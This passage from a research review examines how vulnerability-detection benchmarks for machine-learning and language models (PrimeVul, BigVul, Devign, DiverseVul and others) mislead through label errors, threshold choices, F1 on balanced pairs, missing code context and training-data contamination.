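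The effect of the project mix is harder to estimate. When Lbath and Amini made sure that no project appeared in both training and held-out data, accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. But Chen and colleagues had seen F1 fall steeply on unfamiliar projects. The results probably differ because Lbath and Amini tested on pairs. Both halves of a pair come from the same project, so a model gains nothing by recognizing which projects have more flaws, whereas doing so can raise its F1 on the full dataset.

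### The decision threshold and the limit on false alarms

Most classifiers give each function a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag the function as vulnerable if the score exceeds a threshold. Many researchers leave the threshold at 0.5. Lowering it finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms, so moving the threshold can change F1 a great deal even though the model stays the same.

*VulnBench* (Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra, 2026) ran CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, NatGen and two versions of CodeT5 on eight datasets with the same software. Choosing the decision threshold properly improved F1 by up to 54%. A new model can therefore appear to beat an old one only because its developers tuned its threshold and left the old model's at 0.5.

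Ding and colleagues proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score, which avoids this problem. They set each model's threshold so that its false positive rate is at most 0.5%, then report the share of vulnerable functions it misses. On PrimeVul's test set, the limit allows about 126 false alarms. The score does not depend on the base rate because it treats vulnerable and safe functions separately.

By this measure, StarCoder2 found 31% of the flaws on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul, a tenfold fall even with the effects of threshold and base rate removed. The 0.5% limit reflects a judgment about how many false alarms developers will tolerate, and a different limit would give different figures.

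F1 can also rise without any gain on this measure. Ding and colleagues tried a training method that pushes apart a model's internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions. With this method, UniXcoder's F1 rose from 21.4% to 24.5%, but the share of flaws it missed at the false-alarm limit also rose, from 89.2% to 90.5%.

### Judging functions in pairs

PrimeVul also has a paired version. Ding and colleagues matched each vulnerable function with its repaired version and kept the pair if the two shared at least 80% of their text. That left 5,480 pairs, 564 of them in the test set. Most later studies use a release with 435 test pairs.

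A model can judge both halves of a pair correctly, flag both, clear both, or get them the wrong way round, which is called a "reversed" pair. In 2024, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 12.9% of pairs right, while random guessing got 22.7%. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing.

That conclusion was probably too harsh. GPT-4 got about 73 pairs right and reversed about 47. Random guessing would produce about as many reversed pairs as correct ones, and a gap this large only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 had a slight ability to tell the two versions apart, but it gave both the same answer in 79% of pairs, which kept its score low.

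Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, explain this with a simple formula. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability p. It flags the vulnerable function in a pair and clears the repaired one with probability p × (1 − p), and it reverses the two with the same probability. It therefore gets 25% of pairs right at p = 50%, but only 9% at p = 90%. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives a guesser zero at any p.

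One study tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul and other sources. GPT-5.2 flagged about 88% of the functions as vulnerable. Guessing at that rate would label both functions correctly in about 10% of pairs and reverse the labels in another 10%. GPT-5.2 labeled 11% of pairs correctly and reversed 2%. Its share of correct pairs looks like luck, but its low share of reversed pairs shows that it had some real ability to tell the functions apart. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between the shares of correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero.

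The study also shows that F1 works badly on balanced data. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, because it finds all the flaws and half of its alarms are right. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models in the main comparison, also 67%, although Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were both better at telling the halves of a pair apart. Across six benchmarks, F1 correlated closely with how often a model flagged both halves and had almost no relation to how often it judged both correctly.

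Pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions also contain an irrelevant cue, because most fixes add code. The fixed version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so anyone shown both versions could do well by calling the shorter one vulnerable. Benchmarks usually show a model one function at a time, which makes the cue harder to use, but a trained detector can still learn to recognize added checks.

Cichoń and Dmitruk showed this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. On pairs of vulnerable and fixed code of nearly equal length, the probe typically ranked the vulnerable version as riskier 78% of the time. When the fix had removed code, the rate was only 55%, close to chance.

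### Scores since 2024

General-purpose models that read one function at a time still score low. Cichoń and Dmitruk drew 200 pairs from PrimeVul's test set. Grok 4.3 judged 18% of them correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% and GPT-5.2 got 8%, with margins of error of about five points. Qwen3-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, got 17%. On the larger mixed set, Qwen3-8B reversed 11% of pairs and Opus 4.8 reversed 2%, so Opus scored higher when reversed pairs were subtracted from correct ones.

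Many newer systems give the model more information. Retrieval-augmented detectors look up descriptions or examples of similar flaws and add them to the prompt. Kaniewski and colleagues tested five of them on PrimeVul's pairs with up to 22 open-weight models. The best, Vul-RAG, retrieves descriptions of past flaws, their causes and their fixes. It judged 22% of pairs correctly. Another system, GRACE, had an F1 of 67% with one model but got almost no pairs right, because the model called nearly everything vulnerable.

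The same team then gave Vul-RAG descriptions that they had prepared from the test functions. The right description was now almost always near the top of the search results. The models classified 51% of pairs correctly on average, and the best reached 73%. Models do much better when given the flaw to look for, but even then many fail to determine whether the function has it. These are not fair detection scores, because the test uses the answers.

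Other systems gather context from the rest of the project. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lists suspicious operations in a function and traces the data they use through the surrounding code. One agent argues for and against each suspicion, and a second checks the arguments against the trace. The system judged 122 of 435 pairs correctly, compared with 96 for the best earlier system in the paper's tests.

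*VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces a system that combines retrieved descriptions of flaw types with information about the function's structure and purpose. *CLEAR* (2026) introduces another system made up of several agents.

Lbath and Amini's detector, Reva, gives a language model the function with some context, then uses a trained probe to read the model's internal activity instead of asking for a verdict. It takes about one second per function. Accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower when they asked the same models for a direct yes or no.

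*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) has the highest published score, which Cichoń and Dmitruk give as 64% of pairs, well above everything else in the table. Its agents first write a specification of how the code should behave.

| System and underlying model | Source of the result | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | Ding and colleagues | 12.9% | 8.3% |
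| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 9% | not given |
| Grok 4.3 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 18% | not given |
| CLEAR | *CLEAR* | 19.2% | 8.6% |
| Vul-RAG, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Kaniewski and colleagues | 22% | not given |
| Reva, GLM-5.3-Flash | Lbath and Amini | 22.3% | 2.3% |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | Lbath and Amini | 26.0% | 7.6% |
| AEGIS | Fang and colleagues | 28.0% | not given |
| VulTriage, GPT-4o | Tang and colleagues | 33.8% | 6.7% |
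| Agents with a written specification | Wang and Huang | 64% | not given |

These scores are hard to compare because they depend on the underlying model and on who ran the test. Lbath and Amini could not reproduce VulTriage's 33.8% with GPT-4o. They measured between 14% and 26% on three open-weight models, and Kaniewski and colleagues got at most 21% on other models. VulTrial, in which agents debate a verdict, has a published score of 18.6% with GPT-4o, but *CLEAR* reports 8.3% for it. So beating another paper's figure by a few points is weak evidence of progress.

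The ranking also depends on the measure. VulTriage on GLM-5.3-Flash gets more pairs right than Reva does on the same model, but it also reverses more pairs. When reversed pairs are subtracted from correct ones, Reva leads by 20.0 points to 18.4. Lbath and Amini take Reva's small number of reversals as a sign that it detects the flaw itself, but its probe could also be responding to the extra checks that repaired functions tend to contain.

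None of the systems with available false positive rates would be practical for everyday vulnerability detection at these settings. Reva flags about 40% of the safe functions in the pairs, and VulTriage flags between 46% and 76%, depending on the model. The rates on a whole project would probably be lower, because each of these safe functions is nearly identical to a vulnerable one and so is harder to classify than ordinary code.

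### Errors in PrimeVul itself

The audit by Zhang and Chen largely supports PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels. In the release they used, the agent confirmed 5,537 of 6,004 (92%), overturned 87 (1.5%) and left nearly all the rest undecided. It confirmed 56% of DiverseVul's labels. Since PrimeVul draws on both BigVul and DiverseVul, this is good evidence that the two labeling rules work.

The agent made mistakes too. Two authors reviewed 100 of its PrimeVul confirmations without knowing what it had decided, and their conclusions supported 91 of them. In one of the other nine, the fault occurred in a calling function before the labeled function received the input. If the sample is typical, about 84% of the labels have solid evidence, which is close to the original estimates of 86% and 92%.

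"Confirmed" means only that the function had a real fault, which need not be the one in the CVE record or one that an attacker could reach. The fault may persist after the fix, in which case both halves of the pair are vulnerable and a model that correctly flags both gets no credit. Zhang and Chen did not audit the "safe" labels in the same way, so the share of such pairs is unknown.

Wang and Huang found ten cases in PrimeVul where similar code has opposite labels. For example, the function gen_assignment in the programming language mruby appears once as safe, because developers had just repaired CVE-2022-0717, and once as vulnerable, because it still contained CVE-2022-1276. The two entries differ by a single character, so a hash comparison treats them as different functions. A "safe" label in PrimeVul often means only that developers had fixed one particular flaw.

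*VulnLLM-R* (2025) also reports, from a manual check of PrimeVul samples, that some functions cannot be judged from their own code alone. This limits the score a model can legitimately reach, even with correct labels.

The audit gives some idea of how much the format matters. Claude Opus 5.0 triggered a fault in 92% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions when it had the project's history, the fixing commit and tools for running the code, and spent about 20 minutes on each function. Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly older model, judged 9% of pairs correctly from the text of single functions. The two figures are not comparable, because Opus 5.0 knew what the developers had changed and so did not have to find the flaw unaided. But a low score on PrimeVul is a poor guide to what a model can do when it can build and run the program.

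## High scores from word counts alone

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained a classifier using only the word counts of each function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector. They also examined 300 functions labeled vulnerable and judged that none of the real flaws among them could be confirmed from the function's code alone.

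Most research on machine-learning detectors relies on tests of this kind. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function is vulnerable, and the share reached 95% in 2024. Only 10 papers classified whole files, programs, commits or repositories.

### The word-count experiment

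Counting words discards their order, so the conditions "length > limit" and "limit > length" produce identical counts, although only one may be the right check. A classifier given only word counts therefore can't determine what a function does.

Risse and colleagues used gradient boosting, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column of the table is a baseline calculated from the share of functions labeled vulnerable in each dataset.

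| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% | 10% |

The BigVul result is the most striking because the baseline is so low. On Devign, F1 is a poor measure of either model because nearly half of the functions are labeled vulnerable, so a detector that flags everything scores higher than word counts and close to the best published model. Accuracy is more informative. Always answering "safe" would be right 52% of the time, while word counts were right 63% of the time and the best published model 68%. Word counts alone therefore achieved about 70% of that model's improvement over always answering "safe".

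The experiment proves that a model can pass these tests without detecting flaws. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that the published models may not do this, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways. Elsewhere, however, they call irrelevant cues the only plausible explanation for the high scores. They base this partly on earlier work, in which Risse and Böhme found that leading detectors were barely better than chance at distinguishing flawed functions from their repaired versions.

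Other researchers have found that the names of variables and library functions can serve as cues. Function length may be another cue, since a long function contains more words and a fixing commit is more likely to change it.

Word counts do not work on every dataset. On DiverseVul, the classifier did hardly better than flagging every function as vulnerable, so the 48% that Chen and colleagues reported must depend on something more than word frequencies. That could still be an irrelevant cue, such as the project-specific coding habits they suspected. They ran their main tests on DiverseVul merged with five older datasets, so their score and the classifier's may not come from the same functions.

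### Why audits of the labels disagree

For the label check, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of the three datasets. Two security researchers independently read each function's fixing commit and any CVE record, then decided whether the function was the source of a real security flaw. This took more than 150 hours. The two agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

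They confirmed 39 of the BigVul labels, 47 of the Devign labels and 65 of the DiverseVul labels. In BigVul and DiverseVul, the most common error was labeling a function as vulnerable when developers had changed it only to fit the repair, as with load_png in the invented image library. In Devign, just over half of the errors came from commits that had not fixed a security flaw.

Other teams have checked the same datasets and reached different figures:

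| Audit | What counts as a correct "vulnerable" label | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | The changed lines relate to the reported flaw | 54% | 80% | not checked |
| Risse and colleagues | The function is the source of the flaw | 39% | 47% | 65% |
| Ding and colleagues (Devign), Chen and colleagues (the others) | The function is a security risk by itself | 25% | 24% | 60% |
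| Zhang and Chen | An agent triggered a fault and traced it to the function | 40% | not checked | 56% |

The estimates for Devign range from 24% to 80%. Each team checked 50 to 100 functions, so the margins of error are roughly 10 to 13 points, too small to explain the range.

Part of the gap comes from the 18% of labels that Ding and colleagues rejected because the flaw was spread across several functions. Accepting those labels would raise their figure from 24% to 42%, close to the 47% that Risse and colleagues reported. Croft and colleagues were even more lenient.

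The teams also disagreed about which changes were related to security. Croft and colleagues attributed 16% of their Devign sample to unrelated edits or to commits that were not security fixes. Risse and colleagues put the equivalent figure at 31%, and Ding and colleagues put it at 58%. Devign's makers first searched commit messages for keywords, which also picked up ordinary changes, as it did in D2A.

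Risse and colleagues offer another explanation, that the 80% covers both "safe" and "vulnerable" labels. This appears to be a mistake, because Croft and colleagues checked only functions labeled vulnerable.

Experts often disagree about the same function. Zhang and Chen compared the verdicts of Croft's and Risse's teams on 70 BigVul functions that both teams had checked. The teams agreed on 77% of them, compared with about 49% expected by chance. Any single figure for label accuracy therefore depends heavily on the reviewers and the definition they use.

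### The highest score a perfect detector could get

As in the invented commit, wrong labels limit the F1 that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose that a share q of the "vulnerable" labels in a test is right. A perfect detector flags only those functions, so its precision is 100% and its recall is q. This gives:

highest F1 = 2 × 1 × q ÷ (1 + q) = 2q ÷ (1 + q)

For BigVul, q is 0.39 and the result is 0.78 ÷ 1.39, or 56%.

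| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels (Risse and colleagues) | F1 of a perfect detector | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39% | 56% | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 47% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 79% | 11% | 48% |

Only 39 of every 100 functions labeled vulnerable in BigVul actually are, so a perfect detector would score 30 points below the word-count classifier. To score 96%, a detector must flag at least 93 of those 100 functions, even if it raises no false alarms elsewhere. That means flagging at least 54 of the 61 harmless functions, which the benchmark would count as correct detections.

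The calculation assumes that the audited sample resembles the test set, and that a perfect detector would apply the same definition of "vulnerable" as the auditors. It also assumes that every "safe" label is right. If some functions labeled "safe" are vulnerable, a perfect detector would flag them too, and these alarms would count as false positives, which would lower the limit.

The conclusion about BigVul holds whichever audit is right. Croft and colleagues found that 54% of the labels were correct, which means a perfect detector could score at most 70%. Zhang and Chen's agent overturned 43% of the labels, and even if all the others were correct, including those it left undecided, the limit would be 73%. A perfect detector could score 96% only if at least 92% of the labels were correct, and the share is far lower in every audit.

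The evidence on Devign is less clear. The best published F1 of 68% is above the limit implied by Risse and colleagues' audit, but the 80% label accuracy that Croft and colleagues found would allow an F1 of 89%. On DiverseVul, the published score is below the limit, so wrong labels do not rule out that the model detects real vulnerabilities.

When Zhang and Chen re-scored BigVul detectors against corrected labels, F1 fell, which directly supports the argument. They then retrained five detectors on corrected labels, and four improved on the corrected test. Those models had evidently learned some incorrect patterns from the original labels.

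### Flaws that depend on other code

Even with correct labels, judging functions in isolation would still be a problem. Risse and colleagues found that none of the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable contained enough code for a reader to establish the flaw from the function alone. The two reviewers agreed 98% of the time on whether the function's code was enough.

One of their examples is a function from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library for phones and other small devices. The function splits an array into equal parts, and the caller sets the number of parts, num_splits. It first checks that the array's size is divisible by num_splits, which requires dividing by num_splits. An attacker who can set num_splits to zero can therefore crash the program (CVE-2021-29599).

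Nothing in the function shows whether num_splits can be zero. If every caller rejected zero beforehand, the same lines would be harmless. DiverseVul labels the function vulnerable because some caller let a zero through, but a model given only the function doesn't have that information.

For 73 of the 151 functions, the answer depended on what another function does. For another 64, it depended on the values that callers pass in, as with num_splits. The rest depended on global settings, type definitions or the machine running the program.

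Whether a function labeled safe is actually safe can also depend on the program around it. Risse and colleagues took 30 such functions from each dataset and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. For example, HTTP_Clone, from the web cache Varnish, crashes if a caller passes it a null pointer.

These results show that a function's code is rarely enough to determine with certainty whether the function is flawed, but the code can still provide useful evidence. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more likely to be flawed than one that checks the number first, and a detector could legitimately learn this. The reviewers' rules also made dependence on context more likely, because reviewers blamed the function when developers could have repaired a flaw in either the function or its caller. Under that rule, whether almost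 any missing check counts as a flaw depends on what callers do.

So a detector that reads single functions could do better than chance, but it should make many mistakes. That makes near-perfect scores hard to explain, especially on BigVul, where most of the "vulnerable" labels are also wrong.

### Tests that provide the whole repository

Risse and colleagues suggest remedying this by giving the model the rest of the project, but warn that it may not be enough, because methods that ignore that context already score well.

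JITVul, a benchmark that Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built from PrimeVul, bears out the warning. It covers 879 CVE records and 91 types of flaw. For each record, it has the vulnerable and repaired versions of one function, along with the repository as it stood at the time. The team tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in three ways:

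- The model saw only the function.
- The model also saw up to five related functions, chosen automatically from those that call the function or that it calls.
- The model worked as an agent and could look up callers, called functions and definitions as it needed them.

They also varied the prompt. In the fuller version, they asked the model to reason step by step and showed it ten worked pairs of flawed and repaired code.

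| GPT-4o setup | F1, basic prompt | Pairs correct, basic prompt | F1, fuller prompt | Pairs correct, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 66.0% | 1.0% | 64.4% | 17.6% |
| Function and related functions | 63.3% | 1.0% | 61.1% | 18.8% |
| Agent | 57.8% | 17.6% | 52.6% | 18.9% |

The model with no context had the highest F1 but judged only 1% of pairs correctly. It flagged nearly everything, which gives an F1 of about 67% on a balanced test. Anyone who ranked these systems by F1 would have concluded that context hurts performance.

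In paired evaluation, the agent led the function-only model by nearly 17 points with the basic prompt but only about one point with the fuller prompt. GPT-4o-mini gained more, from 11.8% of pairs with its best function-only prompt to 20.2% with its best agent prompt. Automatically supplying related functions gave GPT-4o little benefit and often made GPT-4o-mini worse.

JITVul may understate the value of context. Its vulnerabilities come from PrimeVul. Yildiz and colleagues selected ones that developers had fixed by changing a single function, but did not measure how many of them depend on other functions. Both models are also old now.

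Newer models benefit more clearly. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) collected 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions, with the full repository for each version. In its system, one model generates a hypothesis about the possible flaw and requests evidence, and a smaller model searches the repository and returns what it finds.

| Model | Pairs correct, function only | Pairs correct, with repository | Pairs reversed, function only | Pairs reversed, with repository |
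|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 42% | 12% | 7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 26% | 34% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 30% | 4% | 5% |

All three models improved, even when reversed pairs are subtracted from correct ones. With 100 pairs, the gains for GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2 are uncertain, but DeepSeek's is too large to be explained by chance.

In one Python library, a function for publishing drafts looks safe because it checks that the user has permission to publish. Other files in the repository show that the default rule lets any user publish, and that similar functions also check permission for the particular draft. This function lacks that second check, so a user could publish somebody else's draft.

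Access to more code alone was not enough. Giving DeepSeek the whole source file raised its share of correct pairs from 19% to 26%. When it searched the repository without the second model, it got 24% of pairs correct and flagged 64% of the repaired functions. Sun and Meng attribute this to the amount of raw code the single model accumulated, though their two-model system also benefited from using a different model for searching.

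Many of the correct verdicts also had the wrong explanation. Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare each explanation with the CVE record and the fix, and two security researchers who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4.1's judgments at least 94% of the time. Depending on the model and setup, between 26% and 55% of the correct detections described some other flaw or misidentified the cause. DeepSeek with repository access flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but explained only 36 correctly. Some of the rejected explanations may describe real flaws that nobody has recorded, but a test that scores only the verdict cannot distinguish those from lucky guesses.

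How testers choose the context can also create artifacts. *ChainVul* (2026) points out that many benchmarks supply either the functions that the repair changed or functions picked by a fixed rule, such as direct callers. Neither method guarantees that the context includes the code needed to tell whether there is a flaw. Choosing functions from the repair also uses information that nobody would have before finding the flaw.

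JITVul and the benchmark by Sun and Meng still specify which function the model should examine. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes that help but gives the agent the title and description of the published security advisory. The agent must find where an attacker's input enters the program and where it does harm, each to within five lines. On the 31 advisories with the longest paths between those points, the best of nine combinations of model and agent software succeeded on 7 (23%). That combination used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which succeeded on only 3 with different agent software. All the models were open-weight, and the agents could read code but not run it, so these scores do not show what the strongest systems can do.

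Finding the relevant code and using it are also separate skills. In *VulContextBench* (2026), agents opened most of the security-critical code while exploring a repository, but left much of it out of the evidence they cited at the end.

Repository access therefore makes the question answerable, but grading yes-or-no answers still gives credit for guesses and for correct answers reached for the wrong reasons. Risse and colleagues propose a stricter task in which the model must produce a test case that exploits the flaw, so a grader can check the claim by running the program.

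## Whether language models have memorized the test data

A grader that runs code can confirm that an answer works but cannot determine whether the model derived it or remembered it. Few AI companies disclose their training data in detail, so researchers have to look for signs of pre-training contamination in the models' behavior.

### Leakage in published research

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., NDSS 2026) reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 that relied on language models. Two reviewers read each paper. They judged that data leakage affected, or probably affected, 47 of the 72 (65%).

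The reviewers found direct evidence of leakage in only 20 of the 47 papers. They marked the other 27 as "likely" cases, for instance because the test data was online before the model's training ended. They also defined leakage broadly, to include any training on data that would not be available in practice. Only 10 of the papers discussed the problem.

Evertz and colleagues then leaked test data on purpose to measure the effect. They trained CodeT5+, a code model, to detect vulnerabilities in Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, using 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for the final test. They repeated the training with test functions added, from a fifth of them up to all of them. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 rose almost linearly as they leaked more.

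The formula for duplicates predicts this straight line. With a leaked share of 20%, a gain of 0.08 to 0.11 implies the model scored roughly 0.4 to 0.55 higher on leaked functions than on new ones, although the formula is only approximate for F1.

These figures don't measure how much a commercial model gains from pre-training contamination. CodeT5+ was trained on each leaked function ten times, together with the benchmark's label. A commercial model's training data may include the same function once, in a repository without the label, or a blog post about the flaw.

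### Asking models to recite the answers

The same team tested seven models for memorized PrimeVul data: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and three small open-weight models. They gave each model a project's name, a commit's identifier and the first half of the commit message, and asked for the whole message. They did the same with functions. Each model had 100 tries at each task, and a completion counted as a success if its words overlapped with the original's by at least 75%. None of the completions met that threshold.

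Companies often train their models not to recite text, which could hide memorized data. Evertz and colleagues tried to undo this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full commit messages, but it still failed to reproduce any of the originals. They also searched the web crawls listed in the GPT-3 paper and found no pages from PrimeVul's repositories. They concluded that leakage was unlikely in this case.

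That conclusion is too strong. A result of zero in 100 is compatible with a model that can reproduce up to about 3% of the dataset. A model can also benefit from exposure to a flaw in training without being able to reproduce any of the code. Judging a PrimeVul function only requires identifying whether this version is the flawed one, and a model could have learned that from a security advisory that doesn't include the code. The web-crawl search adds little evidence, because the GPT-3 paper dates from 2020 and many companies train on open-source repositories directly.

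How testers question a model also matters. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more persistent method, used on a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes in Python projects, most of them unrelated to security. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models about each task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and 15 turns to vary its approach, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

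All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new line of code and its line number from only a task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI describes one of GPT-5.2's answers as the exact fix, although the model put the added lines in a different place. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the share of tasks each model has memorized is unknown.

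GPT-5.2 also benefited from memorized information that a recitation test could easily miss. To pass one task in the web framework Django, a solution had to add an option called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that Django had added this option in about version 4.1. This detail from the release notes was enough for the model to pass.

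Recitation tests may be even less informative for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that methods that look for memorized text can find almost no evidence of contamination in such models, even after extensive training on a benchmark. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also hide contamination that was detectable earlier in training.

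The seven older models are also a poor guide to current ones. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, before PrimeVul was available, so it could include the original commits but not the benchmark. The training data of later models could include PrimeVul itself, with its labels, and the many papers that discuss it.

### Open-source and closed-source code

Another approach is to test models on code that has never been public. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues did this in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, presented at the ASE 2025 software engineering conference. They compared 100 flaws from open-source Java projects with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial code-quality checker that has over 1.7 million lines of code. Two of the researchers work for CQSE, the company that makes Teamscale.

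For each flaw, the model received the full text of every file that the developers later changed to fix it. The model then listed suspected vulnerabilities and the methods (Java's term for functions) involved in each. It scored a detection if the developers had changed any of the listed methods. Each listed vulnerability that involved none of the changed methods counted as a false alarm.

The team also divided the open-source flaws by the year of their CVE record. The table gives F1 scores for both comparisons.

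| Model | Knowledge cut-off | Open-source (100 flaws) | Teamscale (35 flaws) | Open-source, before 2023 (81 flaws) | Open-source, 2023 onward (19 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 71% | 51% | 74% | 56% |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 65% | 40% | 70% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 51% | 32% | 52% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 57% | 28% | 59% | 48% |
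| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 51% | 35% | 52% | 46% |

All five models did worse on Teamscale. Average F1 fell from 59% to 37%, and average precision from 56% to 34%. The fall in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini.

Memorization or a difference in difficulty could explain this gap. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale is a single system and that its flaws may be unusually complex. They divided both sets into injection flaws, where a program treats an attacker's input as code or commands, and access-control flaws. F1 fell by an average of 27 points on access control and 16 points on injection.

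The access-control flaws in the two sets may not be comparable. All 46 open-source flaws were path traversal (CWE-22), where an attacker uses a file name containing ".." to reach files outside the permitted folder. Code with this flaw often follows a recognizable pattern. Teamscale's records did not include CWE types, so its 25 access-control flaws may be more varied. Some could be missing permission checks, which are hard to notice because nothing in the code looks wrong.

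The injection flaws are probably more alike across the two sets, and GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale's, with an F1 of 67% compared with 63%. But Teamscale had only ten injection flaws, so one or two answers could account for the difference. The scoring may also have favored one set, because a fix that changed many methods gave the model more chances to score a detection, and the study does not adjust for this.

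Comparing older and newer flaws avoids the differences between open and closed code. All five models did worse on the newer flaws, but the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-4o's recall and o3-mini's recall and F1. The Claude models' training data extends into 2024 and could include nearly all of the newer fixes, so they should have lost almost nothing if memorization were the only cause. They lost 11 and 6 points, which suggests that the newer flaws were somewhat harder. GPT-4o and o3-mini lost more, 18 and 26 points, as one would expect if memorization also played a part, but Gemini lost only 5.

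These differences are weak evidence because they are based on only 19 newer flaws, and Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They add that some of the newer flaws may be in older code that the models could have trained on.

Language models don't always do worse on closed code. Dozono and colleagues cite an earlier study of two other tasks, code completion and summarization, which found a decline on closed code in C++ but no significant difference between open and closed code in C#. The gap on Teamscale may therefore come partly from memorization and partly from the difficulty of the code, and a study with one closed-source system can't separate the two.

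### Poor generalization without memorization

A detector can also do badly on a new dataset without having memorized the one it was trained on. It may have learned patterns that hold throughout that dataset, including in functions it has never seen, but not in other datasets.

Models seem to learn such patterns from BigVul. In a revised version of their BenchVul paper, Li and colleagues report training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, on BigVul. The model classified 70% of held-out BigVul functions correctly but only 49% of the real-world functions in BenchVul, where guessing would get 50%.

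Memorization probably doesn't explain the 70%, since near-duplicates made no difference to LineVul's score on BigVul. An earlier version of the BenchVul paper has a similar result for UniXcoder on C and C++ code. After training on BigVul, UniXcoder flagged 99% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions but also, judging by its precision, about 88% of the repaired ones.

The same team built a new training set, TitanVul, to see how much higher-quality data would help. They merged seven public datasets, including BigVul, CVEfixes and PrimeVul, into 304,726 pairs, each containing a function before and after a fix. About two-thirds of the pairs were duplicates or had identical versions. For the rest, one language-model agent judged whether the change was a real security fix, a second criticized that judgment, and a third made the final decision. This left 38,548 vulnerable functions with their fixes,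 and a manual audit found 94% of the pairs valid.

Li and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on TitanVul. It reached 88% accuracy on the real-world part of BenchVul and 79% on the artificial examples of rare flaws they had added to the benchmark. Adding similar artificial examples to the training data raised accuracy on the real-world part to 93%.

Data quality mattered more than quantity. In the earlier version of the paper, UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul was 65% after training on all the public datasets, combined and deduplicated, and 77% after training on the smaller TitanVul.

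These results probably overstate how well TitanVul would work on ordinary code. BenchVul's real examples come from the same seven datasets. The team removed functions that appeared in both collections, but other functions from the same projects can remain. They also kept only flaws that a reader could understand from the function alone, but Risse and colleagues had found none of these among the 151 flaws they confirmed. On real code, TitanVul led the next-best training set by only about four points.

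Researchers can separate leakage from a real gain in skill by comparing a model's scores on test records that overlap with its training data and on records that do not. If extra training data has made the model more skilled, its score should rise on both. In *BenchGuard*, Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on vulnerability classification and found that the score inflation disappeared on records that did not overlap, so they attributed it to leakage. This method works when researchers control the training data, but outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model because they do not know which records the model has seen.

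### Recall in repair benchmarks

Code-writing tasks can give more direct evidence of memorization, because an agent's code may contain distinctive text from the original fix. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit that looked for such evidence, conducted by Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools. The audit used SusVibes, a benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). In its tasks, agents write features for real projects in places where human developers once introduced a vulnerability. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether it is secure.

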